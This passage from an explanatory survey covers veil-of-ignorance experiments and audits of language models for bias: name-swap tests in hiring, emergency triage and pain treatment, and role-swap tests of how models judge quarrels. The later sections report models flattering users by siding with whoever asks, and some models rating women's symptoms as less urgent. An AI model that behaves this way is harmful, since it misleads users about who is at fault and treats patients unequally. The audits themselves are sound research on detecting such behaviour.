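Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and applied the veil to single dilemmas instead of whole societies. Participants in the veil condition were first asked what they would selfishly want to happen if they might be any of the people affected. They then made a moral judgement, stated a policy preference or made a choice about money in the ordinary version of the dilemma. In the simpler experiments, the control group saw only the ordinary version.

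In experiments using three dilemmas, people who first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance were more likely to choose to help the greater number when they later answered the ordinary version. In one dilemma, pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone who might be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of living if the push goes ahead and a one-in-six chance if it doesn't. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes another, in which nine earthquake victims need the oxygen that is keeping one patient alive. The third involved a real donation. According to *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020), $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States, and the American participants imagined a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians.

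The same team ran two more studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients who needed it. A 65-year-old had arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and either would live to 80 if saved. The veil group imagined having an even chance of being either patient. Both the veil and control groups judged whether the doctor could acceptably give the ventilator to the younger patient. In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of the veil group and 53% of the control group found this acceptable. In the second, with 1,256 people in the main analysis, 61% and 53% did.

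The second study was also large enough to compare age groups. In the control group, only 33% of participants aged 60 or over accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, which looks like self-interest. After the veil exercise, 62% did, and age no longer predicted the answer. Only 110 participants were 60 or over, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result held when the researchers added back the participants who had failed a comprehension question.

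The veil changed these participants' choices, but their real age still seems to have influenced their answers. When asked the selfish question, 83% of those aged 18 to 30 wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, compared with 62% of those aged 60 or over, even though everyone was told to imagine the same even odds of being either patient. As Neuman points out, nobody can really forget who they are just because an experimenter asks them to.

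### Helping the worst off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and got a different result. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where each member had their own field. Some fields had many trees and others few, and participants were promised a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant would either collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richest fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Participants behind the veil chose without knowing which field was theirs, while the control group knew before choosing.

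In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to choose to help the worst off. The table gives the results as odds ratios. For example, if half the control group chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the veil group did.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Choosing to help the worst off (95% interval) | Keeping one's choice when it no longer paid |
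|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No significant effect |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | No significant effect |

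The first study's 9.3 is probably too high, given its wide interval and the 2.6 in a repeat almost four times the size.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the harvests, but the principles had neutral labels instead of descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues infer that people need a description in words before being behind the veil leads them to think about fairness. That is plausible, but participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often in study 5, so they may have thought about it without changing their choice. A moderate effect could also have gone undetected in a sample this small. The phrase "most disadvantaged" can't explain the earlier results by itself, because the control groups had read it too.

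The last column comes from a test that is close to a role swap. After the harvest, each participant was randomly given a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative responses came from participants whose principle had just helped them but would not help them in the new round. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst off and now had a rich field, 66% of the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group did. The test carries out the reversal that Hare asks the creditor to imagine. But the extra round was hypothetical, so keeping a principle cost nobody any money.

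### Why the two results differ

Huang's participants chose between options with the same worst outcome. Somebody dies whether or not the stranger is pushed off the footbridge, and somebody stays blind wherever the $200 goes. Maximin therefore favors neither option, and an impartial chooser can mainly compare how many people each one helps.

In the ventilator case, maximizing the average and maximin, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, both favor the younger patient if we count whole lifespans rather than only the years still to come. Giving the ventilator to the first arrival offers a person behind the veil an even chance of 15 more years, or 7.5 on average, while giving it to the younger patient offers an even chance of 55, or 27.5 on average. The worst outcome is death at 25 under the first policy and death at 65 under the second. The studies show that the veil weakened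 self-interest, but they can't show which of the two rules replaced it.

Weidinger's participants, by contrast, had to choose between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off players. Because fields were assigned at random, a person who cared only about their expected bonus would have maximized the total, but most people behind the veil did not. The experiment offered no compromise, and the choices of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups suggest that many participants would have taken one.

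Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Huang and colleagues gave people exact odds, which encourages calculation, and asked for their judgement about imaginary lives after lifting the veil. Weidinger and colleagues recorded the choice people made behind the veil, with a modest bonus at stake. Nobody has separated these influences, but the difference in options alone could produce most of the contrast in results.

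### Is it only caution, or only perspective-taking?

If people behind the veil help the worst off because they fear becoming one of them, their choices reflect their tolerance for risk and show little about fairness. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* makes this criticism of Rawls, attributing his conclusion to pessimism and a dislike of risk and of unknown odds.

Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea with a questionnaire. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political orientation for at most 2.5%, and mentioning fairness when explaining the choice for 51.2%. The last figure somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. Study 4 also complicates the fairness explanation. Its participants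 knew that the other players were bots, to whom nobody owes fairness, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. Either caution or a habit of fair play that carries over to bots would explain this result.

In an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues summarise, participants behind the veil gave the worst position more priority when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Caution should be the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, most likely concern for others. Caution therefore probably explains only part of what people do behind the veil.

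One experiment with 735 people tested the objection that the veil in Huang's studies merely makes people consider everyone's point of view or do some arithmetic. In its scenario, a self-driving car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, while a comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups handled the same numbers and considered the same people, but only the veil group had an equal chance of being each person. The veil group later gave more support to a car that saves the nine. This comparison alone can't rule out that people simply repeated their first answer (anchoring), but Huang and colleagues report that their full set of experiments does.

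Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, argue that participants should have even odds of being on either side, so that self-interest favours neither. According to Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Martin's team objected that Huang's participants expected to be among the nine and could choose selfishly. When the team gave people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, support for saving the greater number still rose. This is evidence that selfish odds don't fully explain the effect. But even odds don't make a better veil, because with one passenger and nine pedestrians they give the passenger nine times the weight of any pedestrian, whereas Harsanyi's veil gives every person the same weight.

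Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a moral judgement gains some support if most people favour it behind the veil, provided that the veil is effective and robust. The veil is arguably effective, since it removed the age gap in the ventilator judgements. Its robustness is harder to defend. Study 5 found no effect without descriptions in words. Bruno and colleagues gave Italian participants a Rawls-style veil, then a Harsanyi-style one, then none, and found that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people learned the facts.

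### Language models behind the veil

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Each agent had instructions to behave like a college student, a memory of limited length and a bank balance that rose with its pay. The agents took turns speaking and then voted in secret. The main run used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and further runs used other American models and Chinese models.

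| What the group agreed on | Students | Gemini | Other US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average above a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 21 | 15 |
| Highest average within a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The Gemini groups reached the students' favourite answer more often than the students had, but the Chinese models chose maximin almost as often as the compromise. The language of the instructions also mattered. In English, 30 of 34 groups settled on the compromise, while in Spanish only 17 did and 15 failed to agree. People's answers may also vary between languages. It would still be rash to generalize from any of these figures to how AI models in general judge fairness, particularly as newer models have replaced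 all of those tested.

It is also unclear what the veil hid from the agents. Their only income was a number in their instructions, and no control group was told its income class before choosing. The original experiment is famous, so it may have been in the models' training data. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of how models divide resources made them outside planners, a role with no self-interest for a veil to remove.

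A more informative design would vary what the model knows about its own position. Neuman proposes asking the same question with no assigned identity, with a stated identity such as employer or worker, behind a veil of ignorance with no probabilities given, and with an equal chance of being each person. If the last two versions produce different answers, the model is responding to the structure of the problem, not just to the word "fairness". Neuman also suggests using invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, to see whether decisions change only when familiar labels replace the invented ones.

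In the storm case, even a perfect result in such an experiment would not show that a model treats households impartially. Deck's agents chose general principles, which don't identify the people affected. A model could endorse a guaranteed minimum for every household and still send the crew out less readily when the household is Omar's.

### Hiding names and swapping them

Rawls's veil keeps choosers from knowing their own position. A dispatching agent has no home at risk in the storm, so hiding the parties' identities from it is more useful. Researchers and institutions call this blinding, and *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's veil to discuss it.

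If the utility blinds the agent by removing both names from the case file, the agent can't treat Greta and Omar differently because of their names. But the utility can't learn what the agent would have done with the names in view, because an agent that strongly prefers Greta would act the same as one with no preference. Swapping the names instead of removing them reveals the gap between 90% and 70%, but doesn't close it.

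Harsanyi's veil would miss that gap for another reason, which is that it averages over the assignments instead of comparing them, as a role-swap test does. The agent sends the crew to the cold house in 80% of runs on average, the same as an impartial agent that does so in 80% of runs whoever lives there.

Hiding the parties' identities is the obvious remedy when a swap reveals a problem, but it has limits. A street name or the language of a phone call can reveal much of what a hidden name would. An agent that has to phone the householder or open an account needs the name at some point. Neuman also warns that hiding an identity can hide facts that ought to count, since a person told to forget race may also forget what racism has done.

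A tester can combine the role swap with a file that contains no names. Suppose the agent sends the crew to the cold house in 88% of runs with the nameless file. The rate is close to that when Greta is in the cold house (90%) and far below it when Omar is (70%), which suggests that his presence lowers the rate more than hers raises it. The swap alone couldn't show this. The nameless file is not quite neutral, though, because a model may default to the kind of householder most common in its training text.

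## What have name-swap audits of language models found?

A name-swap audit submits the same case to a model twice, changing only a name that signals race, sex or origin. In the latest audits of hiring and pain treatment, names make little difference, and the small gaps that remain mostly favour Black people and women. The results look worse in emergency triage, where at least one model tended to rate women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms. Nearly all of these audits put only one person in each case, so they don't test what a model does when two people need the same thing.

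### The résumé experiments

Economists used name swaps to test employers long before anyone used them to test language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Weinberger's leading example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés. They assigned the names at random, so the white and African-American sets differed on average only in the names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send about 15, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*.

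Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but the gap varied from company to company with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so some companies probably favoured men and others women. An average gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that names don't matter.

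### From employers to models

A model makes the tester's job easier, because it can judge the same application under both names with no memory of having seen it before. Suppose that in *n* pairs the model accepts only the white-named applicant *b* times and only the Black-named applicant *c* times. Two figures then describe the result:

gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

The gap shows which name does better overall, and the flip rate shows how often swapping names changes the answer. A model can have a gap of zero and a high flip rate, either because a name helps in some cases and hurts in others, or because the model's answers vary even when the names stay the same. To tell these apart, the tester has to rerun the identical case and count how often the answer changes, which gives the noise floor.

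Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, review the early audits. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) varied people's demographics across 70 kinds of decision to find discrimination before a model is deployed. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) put names into 42 prompt templates and found that models gave worse advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the worst for Black women. Newer models have since replaced the ones these two studies tested, and several later audits found no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

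Later work also showed how much the result depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models screening job candidates favoured non-white candidates when the job posting used inclusive language and marked them down when it mentioned cultural fit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), discussed in a later section, found that whether the tester asks for ratings or rankings can matter as much as race or sex.

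### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of Kline and colleagues in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the largest hiring audit so far. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of fourteen models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs for sex.

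In the table, a plus sign means white or male names got more callbacks, and "n.s." marks a gap too small to tell from zero.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Race pairs with different answers | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 n.s. | 7.4% | +0.11 n.s. |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 n.s. | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 n.s. | 11.7% | −0.68 |
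| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 n.s. | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 n.s. |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

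GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that favoured white names and the only one that favoured men. Its race gap is almost exactly the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured in American companies. Gao and colleagues call it larger than the human gap, but they compare it with a narrower estimate of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. After correcting for the number of models tested, the race gaps of Gemini and Grok and the sex gap of Gemma are no longer statistically significant.

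Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that the training after a model's initial training on text first overshot and then came closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But this audit included only one model from the older generation. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models from the 2023 era, including GPT-3.5, and found that they hired women about 14% more often than men with the same résumé. Most of the seven also offered women lower pay. So the preference for women is not new, and the direction of the bias can depend on whether the test measures hiring or salary.

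The audit's claim that race and gender gaps go together is even weaker. The correlation is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both figures, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, effectively zero. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women and no clear race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favour of Black names and only a modest one in favour of women.

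The third column of the table is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral, but its answer changed with the name in 7.4% of pairs, about equally in both directions. Names may matter a lot in particular jobs, as they did in particular companies, or the changes may be noise. Gao and colleagues set the models to always choose their most probable answer and assumed that this made the answers repeatable, but it often doesn't, and they didn't run identical cases twice. One sign that something other than names affected the answers is that GPT-oss-120b, given the same instructions, called back 13% of candidates in the race runs and 45% in the gender runs, a much larger difference than any gap in the table.

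### Emergency triage

Medical decisions can harm people more directly. Emergency nurses in many hospitals rate each arriving patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and patients with less urgent ratings wait longer. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models patient files based on real visits to a Boston hospital, with invented first names. They made 9,346 pairs of files, changing the patient's sex and first name in the second file but keeping the complaint, vital signs and medication the same. The new name was typical of the same race. In a blinded version, they removed name, sex and age.

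| Model | Rating changed after the swap | Rating changed when blinded | Woman rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. The blinded column casts doubt on that conclusion. With name, sex and age removed, the two files in a pair are identical, so any change in the rating is noise. By that standard, only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly changed their ratings more often because of the swap. The comparison is imperfect because a model's ratings may vary more when a file lacks the patient's age. The only direct check of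 this noise was on Gemini, whose rating changed in 2 of 499 identical reruns.

The flip rate alone is not enough to detect bias, as DeepSeek's results show. Its ratings changed no more often than the blinded ones, but the woman got the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%, whereas noise should affect both equally. For chest pain, the split was 91 to 10. The chest pain result is concerning because doctors have historically treated women's heart attacks less aggressively than men's.

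A more conventional check would have missed it. Among patients DeepSeek rated the same, the hospital had admitted men and women at rates that never differed by more than 1.3 points. By that measure, DeepSeek tied for the fairest of the five models.

Young and Matthews also changed the gender and the name separately in two models to find out which part of the swap mattered. With DeepSeek, changing only the stated gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another typical of the same sex and race, gave 1.02. The stated gender alone was enough to produce a lean against women. Gemini's rating changed in 19.2% of cases when only the gender changed and in 18.5% when only the name did, but in only 11.7% when both changed together. Young and Matthews suggest that a name matching the gender makes the model's ratings more stable. A more mundane explanation is that they ran the separate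 changes through a different provider from the original ratings, so any difference between the providers is counted as an effect of the change.

Their argument that age contributes to DeepSeek's bias also fails. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed name and gender but kept age, and 1.00 when they also removed age. But the 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded file with the original, which still states the patient's sex. The 1.00 comes from comparing two identical files, so it would be near 1 however the model treated age.

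### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews's pain audit, from November 2026, measured noise much more carefully and found almost no differences by race or sex. They tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some of them in several settings. The models read six acute pain cases prepared by the researchers and 50 written by a clinician. The patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the file either stated this or only implied it with a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, and the researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man in the same case.

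None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 0.25 points in all but one of 238 comparisons. The results for how often models offered an opioid are less precise, and nine of the 238 differences could still be larger than 10 percentage points. When each model was analysed separately with a less strict correction, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients whose file stated their race. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer slightly more often than asking again about the same patient did, typically by half a percentage point.

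The choice of model made a far larger difference. The white man received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's, though both models could still pass a swap test.

An early version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of answers. Copying the rating took no judgement that bias could affect, so this version would have made the models look even less biased.

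The pain audit does not overturn the triage audit. The two used mostly different models, and DeepSeek's lean against women was strongest for chest pain, where the decision depends on how dangerous the symptoms are, not how much they hurt. Young and Matthews also limit the result to short cases with short answers.

### What a name carries

Google's Gemma 3, one of the models in the pain audit, at first seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a white man's. The audit included two white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg but only 0.01 higher than Todd. If Greg had been the only white man, the audit might have reported a bias against white men that was really an effect of one name. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a tester who uses one name per group can't check whether a result comes from the group or the name.

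Using more names averages out such oddities, but not the things that the names have in common. A first name also suggests when someone was born, where, and into what social class. If most of the Black names on a list sound poorer than the white ones, ten of them carry the same hint about money as one. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from their names, which is some comfort, but that was a finding about employers. (The deeper objection, that race can't be separated from such things at all, came up under counterfactual fairness.)

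Asian and Hispanic names pose a particular problem because they can suggest that a person is foreign as well as signal ethnicity. The pain audit used Wei Zhang and Hiroshi Tanaka, and nobody checked how people perceive these names. A model might assume that either man is a recent immigrant who speaks little English or has no insurance. A gap for Wei Zhang would then partly reflect assumptions about immigration. Adding the name Kevin Zhang would help separate the effect of those assumptions from the effect of ethnicity.

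The storm example also has this flaw. Greta and Omar differ in sex, probably in ethnicity and religion, and perhaps in how strongly the model associates their names with being foreign. Greta also shares her name with a famous climate activist. A developer who wants to know which of these differences causes the 20-point gap would need to rerun the case with other pairs, such as Greta and Oliver, and Layla and Omar.

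### One applicant at a time

These audits have the model judge one person at a time, partly because the résumé experiments did. Researchers in those experiments wrote to real employers and couldn't control who else applied. Judging people separately also prevents the order of candidates from affecting the result, and it suits tasks such as rating pain, where giving one patient a higher score doesn't require giving another a lower one.

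In the hiring audit, a model could call back as many candidates as it liked, whereas an employer with one interview to offer, or a dispatcher with one repair crew left, has to choose. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of candidates, and it gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 race pairs. The audit doesn't show whom the model would choose in those pairs if a company could interview only one candidate from each. If the company tossed a coin whenever the answers matched, white candidates would keep their lead of 2.1 points. If the model chose instead, the result could range from a 96-point lead for white candidates, if it always chose them, to a 92-point lead for Black candidates, if it always chose them.

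When a model compares two candidates who are otherwise equal, even a slight preference can decide the choice. The comparison could also reduce bias, because the model may detect that only the names differ and avoid favoring either candidate. Audits that present one applicant at a time can't show which of these happens.

In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave three models records of people waiting for a kidney in the United States. For each of 20 kidneys, the models had to choose one of 15 medically compatible candidates competing for it. The researchers shuffled the order of the candidates and ran each choice 15 times. White people made up 41% of the candidates. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a white candidate 16% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 47%. When the records included those facts, the figures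 were 40%, 40% and 27%.

These swings are large, but they are poor evidence of bias. The candidates also differed in age, time on the list and distance from the donor, and the last two often appeared as reasons in the models' answers. With only 20 kidneys, a candidate who is picked for the same kidney in all 15 runs accounts for 5 percentage points of the total, so a handful of candidates could produce the whole pattern.

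Murray and colleagues compared each group's share of the winners with its share of the list, but never swapped identities between candidates. With 15 candidates there are more than a trillion possible assignments, too many to run. But the models also ranked the whole list, so Murray and colleagues could easily have swapped the recorded ethnicities of the first and second candidates, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the kidney still went to the candidate with the same medical facts and waiting time.

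## Do models judge a conflict the same way when the two sides change places?

Models often judge a conflict differently when the two sides change places. When researchers described the same quarrels to eleven models from each side in turn, the models sided with the user both times in 48% of cases on average. That figure overstates how far models favour the user, because the two accounts also differed in content. In experiments that keep the facts fixed, the verdict can still depend on who is speaking and whose argument comes first, but both effects vary greatly in size between models.

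### One quarrel, two tellings

Suppose Omar lends Greta a pump after a storm and asks for it back by noon. At noon her cellar is still filling with water, so she keeps the pump until six, and by then water has ruined $400 of his stock. Omar asks a chatbot whether Greta should pay him, and mentions the deadline and his two unanswered calls. Greta later asks the same chatbot whether she has to pay, and mentions her newborn and the second pump Omar had in his van.

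If we rule out splitting the $400 bill, either Omar or Greta has to pay all of it, so a consistent judge must disappoint one of them.

| Answer to Omar | Answer to Greta | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She should pay | You should pay | Consistent, in Omar's favour |
| She owes nothing | You owe nothing | Consistent, in Greta's favour |
| She should pay | You owe nothing | Backs whoever asks |
| She owes nothing | You should pay | Goes against whoever asks |

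In this role-swap test, the user is the lender in some runs and the borrower in others. If the chatbot rules that the borrower must pay in 85% of runs when the lender asks and in 55% when the borrower asks, the gap is 30 percentage points.

If two verdicts can't both be true, a model that backs both sides must be wrong at least once. A model that does this in a share *s* of quarrels can therefore be right at most 1 − *s*/2 of the time. This limit doesn't apply when both verdicts can be true. For example, if Omar and Greta each ask "Was I unreasonable?", the model can say no to both, because two reasonable people can disagree.

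### Telling both sides that they are in the right

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) used 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that none of these writers was in the wrong. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side, and eleven models judged every version separately, answering only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. The researchers call it moral sycophancy when a model answers NTA to both sides.

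In one pair, a mother calls her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter then refuses to help her. GPT-4o blamed neither of them, while Gemini blamed only the mother.

On average, the models cleared both sides of a quarrel in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. If exactly one side were at fault in every quarrel, at most 76% of the models' verdicts would be right, because one of the two verdicts is wrong whenever a model clears both sides. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both sides' framing in 76% of pairs.

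The score has two weaknesses. It doesn't count cases where a model blames the narrator in both versions, so a model that always did this would get a perfect zero, while one that answered by coin toss would get 25%. The two labels also leave out a verdict the forum allows, that nobody was at fault. A model that took this view had to answer NTA both times, which counted as sycophancy.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

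The same model can also give very different results through the programming interface (API) that developers use and on the consumer chat website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models both ways on 1,000 of these pairs. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. Random variation can't explain such differences, because three repeats on the websites gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs.

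Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate on its website may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. But the same company runs the API, where the rate was almost twice as high. Hidden instructions on the website seem a more likely cause, though the study couldn't test this. The lower rate also doesn't prove that the website is more consistent, since it could come from blaming both narrators more often. Because the website and the API gave such different rates, evaluators who care about what the public sees need to test the public product.

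### Changing the voice but not the side

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept the narrator's side fixed and changed how the story was told. They collected 2,939 posts from the same forum and had another model edit them. Some edits were superficial, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Others changed the point of view, either to a third-person story about "the main person" or to a first-person one without the forum's jargon. Four models made 129,156 judgments, choosing between five verdicts that included "no one at fault" and "all at fault".

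| Model | Verdict changed after a surface edit | Verdict changed after a change of point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly stay within the noise. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs didn't all agree, which is a generous standard. When three runs split two to one, only one of them departs from the majority, so a single rerun would change the verdict less often than 8.3% of the time, perhaps 3 to 5%. Some surface edits therefore probably did matter. The changes of point of view exceed the noise by any standard.

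It is less clear that the point of view itself caused those changes. The third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person versions, which kept the narrator as the speaker, still changed 21.3%. The models also received different instructions for each format. In a smaller test, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) changed 22.5% of verdicts. The change from "I" to "the main person" may therefore account for only about six of the 27 percentage points in the third-person figure.

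The study also gives reason to doubt that models simply agree with whoever is talking. When the narrator added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator more often, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, and three of the four models switched to blaming him when this kind of line was added.

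However, when the models received only the story, with no labels and no request for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The second figure is rough because another model had to infer the verdicts from free text. But the drop is large, and this setup is closer to ordinary use, since people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel rarely ask it to choose from five labels.

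### Changing the order of the parties

In a court case, neither party is the model's user, and both sides get to argue. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Language models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 model set-ups were tested as judges. One experiment kept the arguments the same and reversed the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared.

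When the two sides changed places, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting. Eight of the 20 set-ups leaned consistently in one direction, three towards the party that came first and five towards the party that came second. The other 12 changed their decisions in both directions.

Some of these changes are noise. Suttle and Lillis didn't rerun the same arguments in the same order, but they measured how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. With its larger thinking budget, Gemini did so 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of pairs, so order may have had no effect on the 11% of Gemini's decisions that changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows at most 6% disagreement, yet reversing the order changed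 18% of its decisions. Order probably mattered there, unless the arguments themselves made the model less stable. GPT-5-nano's 58% is not far from the 50% that random choices would produce.

The quality of the arguments also had a large effect. When the strongest of the four models that wrote arguments faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases, depending on the judge, even though each model argued for both sides equally often on average. If chatbots are as easily persuaded by a well-told account of a quarrel, the more articulate neighbour has an advantage even when the two sides don't change places.

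### Who speaks, who comes first and who the parties are

Retelling a quarrel from the other side usually changes both who is speaking and whose version comes first. A tester can separate these effects by putting both accounts of the pump quarrel into one file and independently varying which party is the user, whose account comes first, and whether Omar or Greta is the lender. This produces eight versions. The table gives invented figures for how often a chatbot decides that the borrower should pay.

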